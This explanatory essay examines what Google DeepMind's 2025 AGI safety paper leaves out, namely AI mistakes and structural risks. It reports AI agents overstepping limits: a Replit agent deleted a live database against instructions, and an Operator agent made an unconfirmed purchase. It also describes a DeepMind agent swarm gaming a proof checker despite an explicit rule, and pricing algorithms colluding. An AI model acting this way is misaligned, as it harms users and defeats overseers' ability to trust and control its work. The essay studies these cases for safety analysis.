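# Mistakes and structural risks: what Google DeepMind's 2025 AGI safety paper leaves out

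## What did DeepMind's safety paper leave out, and why?

On 2 April 2025, Google DeepMind, the AI research laboratory that makes the Gemini models, published a 145-page plan for building artificial general intelligence (AGI) without catastrophe. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at the company, wrote it with 29 co-authors. The accompanying announcement, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), describes AGI as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), names four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It sets out plans for only the first two and spends about three pages on mistakes and structural risks.

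Shah and colleagues are concerned with "Exceptional AGI", the fourth level on a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023. Such a system would match or beat the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour technical measures that a developer could quickly add to today's training methods. They call the result a roadmap and say many of its research problems are still open.

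### What counts as severe harm

The plan covers only "severe harm", which Shah and colleagues define as an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They don't set an exact threshold, but they give an example on each side of it. A self-driving car crash falls below the threshold because harms that happen regularly don't count, and human drivers already cause fatal crashes regularly. The permanent destruction of humanity is well above it. They leave society to decide the cases in between, based on how much risk it will tolerate.

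A threshold this high excludes ordinary accidents, however many people they hurt in total. It is also unclear how it applies to gradual harms, since "incident" suits an engineered pandemic but is an odd word for a decline that takes decades and has no date. Shah and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty when they list AI's possible harms to society and add that these may or may not count as severe.

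For most risks from a new technology, Shah and colleagues favour a strategy they call "observe and mitigate". A developer releases the technology in stages and watches for trouble through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find faults). It then tightens safeguards where harm has appeared. Acting earlier has drawbacks, since nobody yet knows which safeguards are right. They cite airline deregulation, which in their view brought large economic benefits and no loss of safety.

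This strategy needs a first incident to learn from, but when the harm is severe, even the first incident must be prevented. The paper's precedent for precaution is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by calculation. Precaution also has a weakness, the "evidence dilemma". Developers must choose safeguards before they have seen the capability that makes those safeguards necessary, and some of that work will turn out to be useless or even counterproductive.

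### Four areas, sorted by remedy

| Area | What happens | Main driver | In the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | Yes |
| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | Yes |
| Mistakes | A short sequence of outputs causes harm that the system did not know would follow and the developer did not intend | The real world is complex | No |
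| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact to cause harm, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it | Incentives, culture and the like | No |

The announcement calls the third area "accidents", but the meaning is the same. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent (a system that uses tools to act over many steps with little human direction) that runs a power grid. The agent does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, which burns out and causes a power cut.

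If a disgruntled engineer tells the agent to overload the line to black out a city, the damage is the same, but this is misuse. If the agent has the maintenance notice and sends the power through anyway, because its training rewarded cheap delivery and never penalised worn-out equipment, this is misalignment. An example of a structural risk needs more actors, such as a dozen companies that compete on price, each with its own agent. Every company trims its spare capacity and postpones repairs, within the rules. One hot afternoon a line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines that have no room for it, and the region goes dark, as it would have even if any one company had kept more in reserve.

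Each of these power cuts needs a different remedy. The engineer should never have had that access. The agent that ignored the notice needed better training and closer oversight, while the agent that never had the notice needed a link to the maintenance records, or a test that would have exposed the gap. The competing companies need a rule about reserves, which none of them can write alone. Shah and colleagues define their risk areas in the same way, by grouping risks that similar mitigations would address. They therefore classify risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, more than by whether the damage comes through hacking or biology.

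The first International AI Safety Report treated loss of control as one danger with several forms, but Shah and colleagues divide it into three categories. If somebody sets an AI system loose on purpose, they count it as misuse. If a system escapes control against everyone's wishes, they count it as misalignment. If people gradually hand over decisions until they are no longer in control, they count it as a structural risk. Their plan covers the first two cases but omits the third.

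The areas overlap, and Shah and colleagues do not think they cover everything. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would be both misuse and misalignment. A later survey, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), uses three categories (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) with the same caveats. It defines malfunctions as cases where AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways, which is broad enough to include most misalignment and most mistakes. DeepMind's scheme separates the two and offers a plan only for misalignment.

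### How much an AI system "knows"

The border depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues read very broadly. More exactly, they call an AI system misaligned if its outputs cause harm for "intrinsic reasons" that the designers would not endorse. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, meaning that the information is somewhere in the model or in the process that trained it. It is enough that researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect the reason, even if the system cannot put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in the outside world. Their example is a joke about death that would normally be funny, made to a user who is at a funeral and has not mentioned it.

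On this reading, a system can be misaligned without hiding anything, and much of what most people would call error counts as misalignment. A lending model that rejects more applicants from minority groups is misaligned if part of it changes the evaluation according to the applicant's protected status. So is a chatbot that praises an argument because the user likes it, having learned that human raters reward agreement. Shah and colleagues even include a trading system whose training left it "honestly" believing that its insider trades were legitimate.

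The remaining mistakes mostly come from missing context. A medical system might read every digital record and still lack what doctors told one another aloud. A system might design a new compound without any information about its destructive properties. If overseers learn all the information the system had and rightly approve of its output, they have ruled out misalignment but not a mistake, because the system may have lacked the crucial fact. Mistakes are therefore the errors that better oversight, the plan's main method, cannot catch.

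The line between mistakes and misalignment is hard to apply, though. One of the paper's own examples of a mistake is an AI system that took sarcasm for serious advice and suggested glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. A model trained on much of the internet has surely read that glue is not food. If a probe could find that fact, or some trace of the sarcasm, in the model's internal activity, the suggestion arguably counts as misalignment. Similarly, the grid agent's failure is a mistake if it never received the maintenance notice, but might be misalignment if the notice was on page 40 of a file it had read. So when Shah and colleagues judge mistakes to be significantly less likely than misalignment to cause severe harm, some of the gap comes from the definition rather than from evidence about accidents.

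### Two definitions of structural risk

Shah and colleagues define structural risk in two ways that do not quite match. In the paper's summary, it is harm that comes from several parties interacting, and that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. In the main text, it is harm that no human or AI intends, with causes that extend over so long a time that there is, in principle, plenty of opportunity to counteract them.

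If trading agents from many firms reacted to one another and emptied a market in ten minutes, the case would pass the counterfactual test, because no single fix would have stopped them. But it would not fit the definition in the main text, because nobody would have had plenty of time to act. The opposite problem arises when one person defers to an AI assistant more and more and gradually loses the ability to run her own life. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his review of the paper, *On Google's Safety Plan*, thought the scheme had missed this case. It fits the definition, because nobody intended it and she had years to notice, but it fails the counterfactual test, because a change in her behaviour alone would have prevented it.

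The paper's examples tend to fit the slow reading, and several concern individuals, such as people whom AI companions draw away from other relationships. The counterfactual test is still the better guide, because it explains that a developer struggles with these risks because making its own system safer does not remove the harm. The condition about time also implies, though Shah and colleagues do not spell this out, that "observe and mitigate" might work after all on a harm that builds slowly enough to allow a response, provided that somebody is observing.

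### Why the plan stops at two

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside partly because nobody is trying to cause them, and they think standard safety engineering, such as testing, handles failures of that kind well. They say it has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, although they admit that this record partly reflects how high the bar for severe harm is. They expect it to work about as well on AI. Where attackers are a concern, defences strong enough to stop a determined opponent should also stop a mistake. And since mistakes come from a lack of ability or information, the industry's existing drive to build more capable systems should reduce them without a special safety effort. Shah and colleagues briefly list four mitigations and name scientific research and military use as the settings where severe harm from a mistake seems most plausible to them.

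The paper calls structural risks serious and does not claim they are unlikely. Its reasons for leaving them out concern the work needed to address them. The area is much bigger than those the paper covers, and each risk often needs its own approach. Many of the remedies are new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to create. Even deciding what counts as a solution may need a political debate among many parties. The paper does offer some indirect help, because better alignment techniques would make it easier for a regulator to hold AI systems to a loosely worded standard.

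DeepMind had different reasons for leaving out the two risks. It saw mistakes as a small problem with known remedies, while it saw structural risks as a large problem with few remedies. The way the paper categorizes risks also leaves some alignment research outside its plan. In 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote about alignment between many people and many AI systems. Shah and colleagues count most harms from failures of that kind as structural, so their plan for misalignment doesn't cover them.

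The paper also leaves out governance, as Shah and colleagues openly acknowledge. They describe their technical approach as half of the picture and governance as "equally if not more important". They give an example from misuse, which the plan does cover. If one company blocks dangerous requests and its rivals do not, an attacker can switch to a rival's system. Similarly, restraint by one developer may achieve little if an incautious competitor races ahead.

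### Risks that wait for evidence

Shah and colleagues left out some other risks because they want to know more before they design anything. One is goal drift, in which a system learns so much while in use that its concepts change and its goals change with them. In 2025 they judged that kind of learning much too weak to cause the problem. They also put off addressing systems that edit their own weights and the new dangers that superintelligence would bring, because nobody can yet describe the capabilities involved.

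Waiting to work on a risk is safe only if there will be a warning. For that, Shah and colleagues rely on "approximate continuity", the assumption that AI capabilities do not jump without a matching jump in computing power and research effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, so safety research would have to speed up with it. They recommend tracking how well AI systems learn in use as a warning sign for goal drift, but they offer no equivalent for mistakes or structural risks. They leave structural problems to "future work" without naming a finding that would start it, even though both mistakes and structural risks already have present-day examples.

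Shah seems to see the plan's limits mainly as problems put off until later. When the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, asked him what the plan would not prioritise, he said the biggest category came from its background assumptions. DeepMind does not try to foresee every problem on the way to superintelligence, and he usually looks between three months and five years ahead. His answer did not mention mistakes or structural risks, but he was worried about governance. In the same conversation, which Wiblin, the host, dates to 4 December 2025, he said AI could speed up technical safety research and leave governance behind. Helping governance keep up was one of the two things he would do if he had to change careers.

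### What readers made of the omissions

The paper got little attention for a plan of its kind, as the host remarked to Shah, and most of the coverage did not discuss its scope. In Fortune, Nolan (2025) focused on the 2030 date and the warning about human extinction, and reported that some experts found AGI too vague a concept to evaluate. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) placed the paper in the context of the race with China. In *Import AI 407*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, commended DeepMind's honesty about misalignment and wondered why such disturbing statements from the industry did not get more attention.

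Mowshowitz was the exception. He read the four areas as "kind of a taxonomy of fault", with structural risks as the cases where nobody is to blame, and he doubted that fault is a good guide to preventing harm. He thought the paper left out both the person who surrenders to her assistant and the user who asks for something harmful without realising it, when the AI system does exactly what she meant. He suggested widening the area of mistakes to include human ones. He also suspected that DeepMind was already wrong to consider goal drift a distant problem.

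He was forgiving about the exclusions because he thought it right to say openly what a plan does not cover and did not expect Google to do the work of governments. He agreed that mistakes are easier to fix when no intelligent adversary is involved, but he expected increasingly important mistakes for a long time and wanted somebody to have a plan for them. Structural risks troubled him far more. He argued that in a world with many superintelligent agents, people would by default soon have no decisions left to make, even if each agent faithfully did what its user asked. He thought solving misuse and misalignment would be fantastic but would still leave humanity on track to lose. He also wanted more on less dramatic structural risks, such as many AI systems each doing a tiny amount of ecological damage that adds up to ruin.

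## Will ordinary safety engineering stop AI mistakes from causing severe harm?

Mowshowitz wanted somebody to have a plan for AI mistakes. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering and companies' defences against attackers already provide one, as long as people keep applying both to AI. They add that there are very few settings where a handful of actions could cause severe harm without hostile intent.

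Defences against attackers may help less than the paper suggests, because many of them only control who gets access, and an AI agent usually has it already. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such cases from 2025. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without asking its user to confirm. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, but its owner, the investor Jason Lemkin, restored it. Operator bought a dozen eggs for $31. Both cases fall far short of severe harm, but neither involved an intruder, so a defence against intruders would not have helped. DeepMind's plan for misalignment would do better, because it treats the AI system as an untrusted insider and limits what it can access, which also restrains an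 agent that is merely mistaken.

The human safety record is reassuring, but it is short for the most severe harms. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 4% a year, the world would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 75 years without one. A clean record of that length rules out very high annual risks but is only weak evidence against moderate ones.

### The four mitigations

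Shah and colleagues' first remedy is more capable AI, which should help with errors like the glue on the pizza. It helps less when the system never receives the information it needs. They say this can happen within a single agent that splits a job into nested subtasks. The part working on a subtask may lack information about the goals and constraints behind it, and the part assembling the results may lack information about how the other parts produced them. They compare this to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, in which upper management did not take concerns from lower levels seriously enough.

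For cases that need more assurance, the paper suggests keeping AI out of settings with extreme stakes. Its example is the 2024 statement by the leaders of the United States and China that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the simplest of the four mitigations, but somebody has to recognise the dangerous setting in advance.

A shield is a separate safety check that an AI system's action must pass before it is carried out. Google used one, among other measures, to keep its data centres within safe operating limits when it let an AI system run their cooling. A temperature limit is easy to write down, but it would be much harder to write down what makes a new chemical compound or a new piece of financial advice safe.

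The last mitigation is staged deployment. Developers build a system to be robust, test it in many settings and raise the stakes gradually as they find and fix faults. Shah and colleagues cite self-driving cars as the model.

An invented example shows how much a shield can help and how shared blind spots limit it. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million consequential actions a year, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. A shield that misses 1% of those 100 harmful actions lets 1 through. Now suppose the company built the agents and the shield on similar models, and the shield shares the agents' blind spot on a tenth of the harmful actions. It passes all 10 of those and misses 1% of the other 90, so about 11 get through. Improving the shield on the other 90 would help little, because cutting its miss rate there from 1% to 0.1% would only reduce the total from 10.9 to 10.1.

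Shared blind spots are a realistic worry. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. A good shield may therefore be a simple mechanism that works differently from the agent, such as a hard cap on payment size. The calculation also leaves out severity. Eleven wrong refunds are a nuisance, but the argument about severe harm depends on whether any of the eleven errors could be much worse.

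### Accidents without a broken part

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the classic case for pessimism in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that a system with two features will eventually have a serious accident, however careful its operators are, because small faults will sooner or later combine. The first feature is that the system's parts can interact in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. The second is tight coupling, meaning that each step follows the last so quickly or rigidly that nobody can intervene.

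Extra safeguards can make this worse because they add parts. In 1966, a piece of zirconium came loose in the Fermi reactor near Detroit and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Engineers had added the zirconium as a safety measure. An AI shield is also an extra part, and operators who trust it may watch the agent less closely.

AI agents that act in milliseconds, for reasons their operators cannot inspect, fit Perrow's description well. But tight coupling is partly a design choice. A company can delay an agent's payments by an hour or keep deleted files for a month, which gives people time to notice an error. Perrow recommended giving up nuclear weapons and nuclear power because he thought no redesign would be enough. DeepMind's advice to keep AI out of extreme-stakes settings is similar.

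Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer whose work Shah and colleagues cite in support of safety engineering, is more hopeful than Perrow. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents often happen when every component does what its designers specified. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software registered this as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors and the software each worked as specified, but the engineers had not thought through how they would interact.

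For Leveson, safety is therefore a property of a whole system, including its managers and regulators, and nobody can establish it by examining one component. This makes DeepMind's argument harder to rely on, because somebody must do safety engineering in her sense afresh for each place an AI system is used, and the developer often doesn't know where it will be used. A hospital that connects a general-purpose agent to its pharmacy would have to do its own analysis, and may not have anyone who can.

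### Do more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes?

If DeepMind is right that better models will reduce mistakes without special effort, the improvement should already be visible. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general-assistant tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

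They scored the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the general tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Newer models were better at estimating how often they succeed, but on the general tasks they were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

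The overall score is weaker evidence against DeepMind's argument than it looks, because it deliberately leaves out harmful errors. Averaging them in would hide rare disasters, so Rabanser and colleagues counted them separately. They had a language model check the customer-service conversations for broken rules, such as unauthorised changes to a booking, and the most capable models broke the fewest. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, and serious violations were rare. On this evidence, more capable models make fewer harmful mistakes, though they still finish tasks inconsistently.

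A test of this size cannot show much about severe harm. Twenty-six tasks with five attempts each make 130 runs, and a perfect score would rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 2%. Civil aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Nobody can confirm such a rate by test flights, so aviation engineers also analyse the design and work out how failures could combine. Engineers cannot yet do this for the inside of a large neural network. They can assume that the network will sometimes fail and analyse everything around it, but safety then depends again on shields and access limits.

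Hägele and colleagues studied what kind of failure remains as models improve. They generally asked a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, which stays the same across attempts, and variance, which does not:

error = bias² + variance

They call the share of a model's error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and a model whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI risk.

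The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the less coherent its errors became. This was true even within a single question, where longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones but much less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models failed more coherently on easy questions and less coherently on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. A larger model can fail less coherently than a smaller one and still fail less often. For example, if total error fell from 40 to 10 while variance fell from 10 to 6 (invented figures), incoherence would rise from 25% to 60%.

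Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, DeepMind set aside a larger part of the problem than it thought. But Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 and took their main measurements on tasks with a clear right answer, where they saw no meaningful flaw in the training objective. They worry that where the objective is flawed, consistent errors will dominate as models improve.

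Random failures also fit poorly into DeepMind's scheme. If an agent gets the answer right on the next attempt, it had the information it needed, so the failure is arguably not a mistake in the paper's sense. There may also be no wrong goal for alignment training to correct. One remedy is to ask several times and combine the answers, which in one experiment reduced variance in proportion to the number of attempts. This works for exam questions but is less useful after an agent has already done damage, such as deleting a database.

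### Waymo as a test of staged deployment

Waymo, DeepMind's sister company at Alphabet, has the longest record with the method that Shah and colleagues recommend. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a company analysis reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026).

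Waymo started with city streets and added highway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. In May 2026 it paused freeway rides because of how its cars performed in construction zones, and in June it reported a recall of 3,871 vehicles, according to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes for cars entering these zones at speed. The software might fail to recognise the zone, or it might wrongly give priority to avoiding some other hazard. The second cause is relevant to Leveson's work because avoiding hazards is what the software is supposed to do.

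The problem came back in the autumn. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. The next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market. It said the recent construction-zone encounters had involved no injuries or collisions.

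Staged deployment contained the fault well. The fault appeared in the newest and smallest part of the service, a regulator had the power to close that part, and the cars kept running in the cities. The fix was less successful, and a similar failure occurred about five months after the recall, at a company with one of the best safety reputations in its industry.

The method also depends on failures being frequent and small. Cars meet roadworks every day, and 270 million miles of driving provide enough injury crashes for a comparison. The evidence on deaths is thinner, because American drivers would cause only about three or four over that distance. Engineers cannot measure a failure rate for a harm that must never happen even once.

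### Who has a reason to be careful?

Safety engineering costs money, so DeepMind's argument depends on companies having a reason to pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two Princeton computer scientists, give the best account of that reason in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that businesses will not want poorly controlled AI because it makes too many errors to be profitable, and that regulation can fill the gaps. They also point out that a company has many options between trusting an AI system completely and having a person approve every action. It can give an agent only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, or install circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold.

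Self-driving cars are also one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. Cruise expanded more aggressively than Waymo, had worse safety outcomes and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit notorious for its lax safety culture. They believe carelessness contributed to both failures. They also worked on the reliability study, whose disappointing results arguably support their view. If agents remain erratic, sensible companies should be slow to give them important jobs.

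Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do, so the companies behind them felt less pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that one company might become so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little consolation. They imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes a catastrophic loss of data. That would be Replit's accident on a scale that might count as severe harm, more because of the agent's reach than the size of its error.

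Their optimism also assumes that companies will adopt AI slowly in consequential work. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes this and also rejects the idea that control without alignment is enough. The speed of adoption matters for mistakes because every precaution in this section takes time, and a company that gives an agent new powers every month cannot learn much from the previous month's accidents.

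Legislators could strengthen the incentive by making developers pay for accidents. In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). A separate bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In Europe, calls for liability rules have resumed since the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). Recent incidents with AI agents, some during testing, have added to the pressure for such rules.

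Liability works well for cases like a deleted database, where the victim can identify the harm and the developer can afford to pay. It does much less to prevent severe harm, because the damage would exceed what any company owns. A developer that can lose at most its own value has too little reason to guard against a loss many times larger.

### The two exceptions

Shah and colleagues name two settings in which a mistake could plausibly cause severe harm. One is scientific research, where an AI system might develop a technology without realising it is dangerous. Their example is mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that make up all known life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Shah and colleagues suggest that if nobody had given such a warning, an AI system might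 have created mirror life without realising the danger.

Human scientists, including Kate Adamala, the warning's lead author, had also been working towards a mirror cell before she and others recognised the danger. The field had years to reconsider because the work was slow and difficult, and AI that speeds up biology would shorten that time.

Three of the four mitigations do little against this kind of danger. A shield can only check for hazards that somebody has thought of. Regulators cannot keep AI out of a dangerous line of research before they know it is dangerous, and staged deployment fails if the first living sample could already cause severe harm. More capable AI is the best hope, since a system that understands immunology well enough might notice the problem before anyone builds the organism. But developers would have to train it to look for the problem, which is safety work that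 the industry's general drive for capability may not produce.

The other exception is military use, where competitive pressure could lead governments to deploy AI despite the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are otherwise optimistic, also exclude military AI from their analysis because of its classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. Many of the conditions that helped with Waymo are missing. Armed forces keep their accidents secret, so others cannot learn from them, and no outside regulator can withdraw a weapon from service. An enemy will also try to create situations that testing did not cover.

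The American and Chinese commitment to human control of nuclear weapons covers the final decision, but that decision depends on information from machines. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm. If an AI system had assessed the same data and confirmed the attack with high confidence, a human would still have made the final decision, but with false information and only a few minutes to make it.

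## What can go wrong when many AI agents interact?

The remedies for AI mistakes mostly deal with one system at a time, and so do most safety tests. But a group of systems can fail even when every member has passed its test. In 2011, two Amazon sellers let simple programs set their prices for the same biology textbook. One program slightly undercut its rival by charging 0.9983 times the rival's price, while the other charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each round of updates therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, enough to take a $100 book past $20 million in 52 rounds, and the actual asking price reached about $24 million. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call the case amusing and harmless, but it shows how two programs can fail together even though either would have looked sensible against a competitor with a steady price.

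AI agents that check one another's work can fail in a similar way. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes mathematical proofs and models from three companies review them. In one case, two reviewers found a proof wrong and the third returned a technical error. The system recorded the error as a rejection, a sensible precaution, but this made the record look like three independent judgements when there were only two. This did no harm because the proof was in fact wrong.

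### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues wrote their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems. They sort failures in groups of agents by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents want the same thing and still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, which have cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which the researchers said have cars pull to the left. Although each model followed its own rules correctly, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the researchers expect better communication to reduce such failures. But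 Anthropic finds that while agents work together efficiently when one uses another like a tool, they still struggle when they have to deal with each other as long-lived equals.

In a conflict, the agents have different goals and end up with a result that is worse for everyone than some available alternative. Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on sharing a fishing lake, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced models, the shared resource survived in only 54% of runs. Aligning each agent better with its own user would not necessarily help, because the users' interests may also clash. More capable agents would not necessarily help either, because they might compete harder.

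Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually at somebody else's expense. In the best-known experiment, published in 2020 by the economists Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, two learning programs sold competing products in a simulated market. In every round each program chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the prices from the round before, and learned by trial and error what earned the most over time. The programs weren't told to cooperate and had no way to communicate, yet they earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over normal competition. When the economists forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own for a few rounds before both returned to high prices, much like how human cartels punish cheating.

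These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, too many for a real shop to run. Language models may not need that training. In 2024 Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and that innocuous changes to their instructions affected how high those prices were.

There is also evidence from a real market, German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins rose by 9% at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28%, but only after both had adopted an algorithm, so a regulator who examined one station's algorithm might have found nothing wrong. These figures are estimates, because Assad and colleagues had to infer from price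 patterns which stations had adopted algorithms.

Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures:

| Risk factor | How it can cause trouble |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, so they bargain badly or deceive one another |
| Network effects | A small error or change spreads from agent to agent |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents that behave badly |
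| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop, as the textbook sellers' programs did |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or commit to threats that they cannot take back |
| Emergent agency | A group has abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Attackers use many agents at once, or one compromised agent compromises others |

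### The swarm that cheated

Google DeepMind saw several of these factors in one of its experiments in 2026. In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, Paglieri and colleagues describe how they tested the way a large team of agents collaborates. They gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, the problems ranged from simple ones to unsolved conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, message one another and study a shared library, to which the system added every proof that passed the checker. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that a fraudulent proof would earn no credit.

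In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one agent found a flaw in the checker that let false proofs pass. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the system automatically added the false proofs to the library, where other agents looking for good techniques learned the trick. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

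Clark and The Next Web both report that 9% of the agents used the flaw without hesitation, 5% held back at first and then joined in, about 24% objected, and the other 62% never noticed. The Next Web adds that the behaviour appeared again in independent runs.

The agents that changed their minds had seen others cheat without consequences, and one concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". The rules also rewarded speed, because a problem closed for good once an agent had an accepted proof. An honest agent could work on a real proof and find that another agent had already received credit for a false one.

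The objectors warned their peers, filed bug reports and suggested fixes, and at least one stopped working in protest. None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could not challenge a proof or remove it from the library, and nobody read their reports during the run.

Tests on single agents could easily have missed the problem. Suppose an agent working alone has a 1% chance of finding such a flaw. Twenty separate tests would then have only an 18% chance of exposing it. In a group of 100, the chance that at least one agent finds it is 63%, and that agent can pass it to the others through a shared library. Testers would also learn little from separate tests about the agents that cheated only after others had.

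Groups of agents can correct their own mistakes when their members have the means. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that reported certified results for 269 of 289 benchmark problems in optimisation. Agents later audited their own checker, found that it had accepted invalid steps, repaired it and withdrew the claim. Their final draft reported certified results for 203 problems. These agents could change the checker and correct the record themselves, though this was not a controlled comparison with DeepMind's swarm.

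Paglieri and colleagues similarly argue that repairing flaws one at a time becomes a contest in which the cheats are faster. They recommend graduated penalties and ways to settle disputes, ideas they borrow from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. They also want to keep the communication channels open, because the library that spread the false proofs also let the objectors discover them.

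### Where fast cascades fit

Under DeepMind's 2025 plan, the cheating counts largely as misalignment. The agents' instructions included the rule, and some agents reasoned explicitly about breaking it. The episode also does not meet the plan's counterfactual test for a structural risk, because a sounder checker would have prevented this exploit. DeepMind controlled the checker, the library and the rule that closed each problem, so it could have changed them without anyone else's cooperation.

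The failure was still partly collective. Some agents cheated because of what others were doing, and the 62% that never noticed still lost their chance at the remaining problems. It also happened in less than half an hour, while the plan's main text describes structural risks as slow enough to leave plenty of opportunity to respond.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 is a cleaner example with higher stakes. A fund company's program began to sell $4.1 billion of contracts tied to American share prices. High-speed trading programs bought some of them and resold them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. The contracts stopped falling after an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds, which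 gave buyers time to return.

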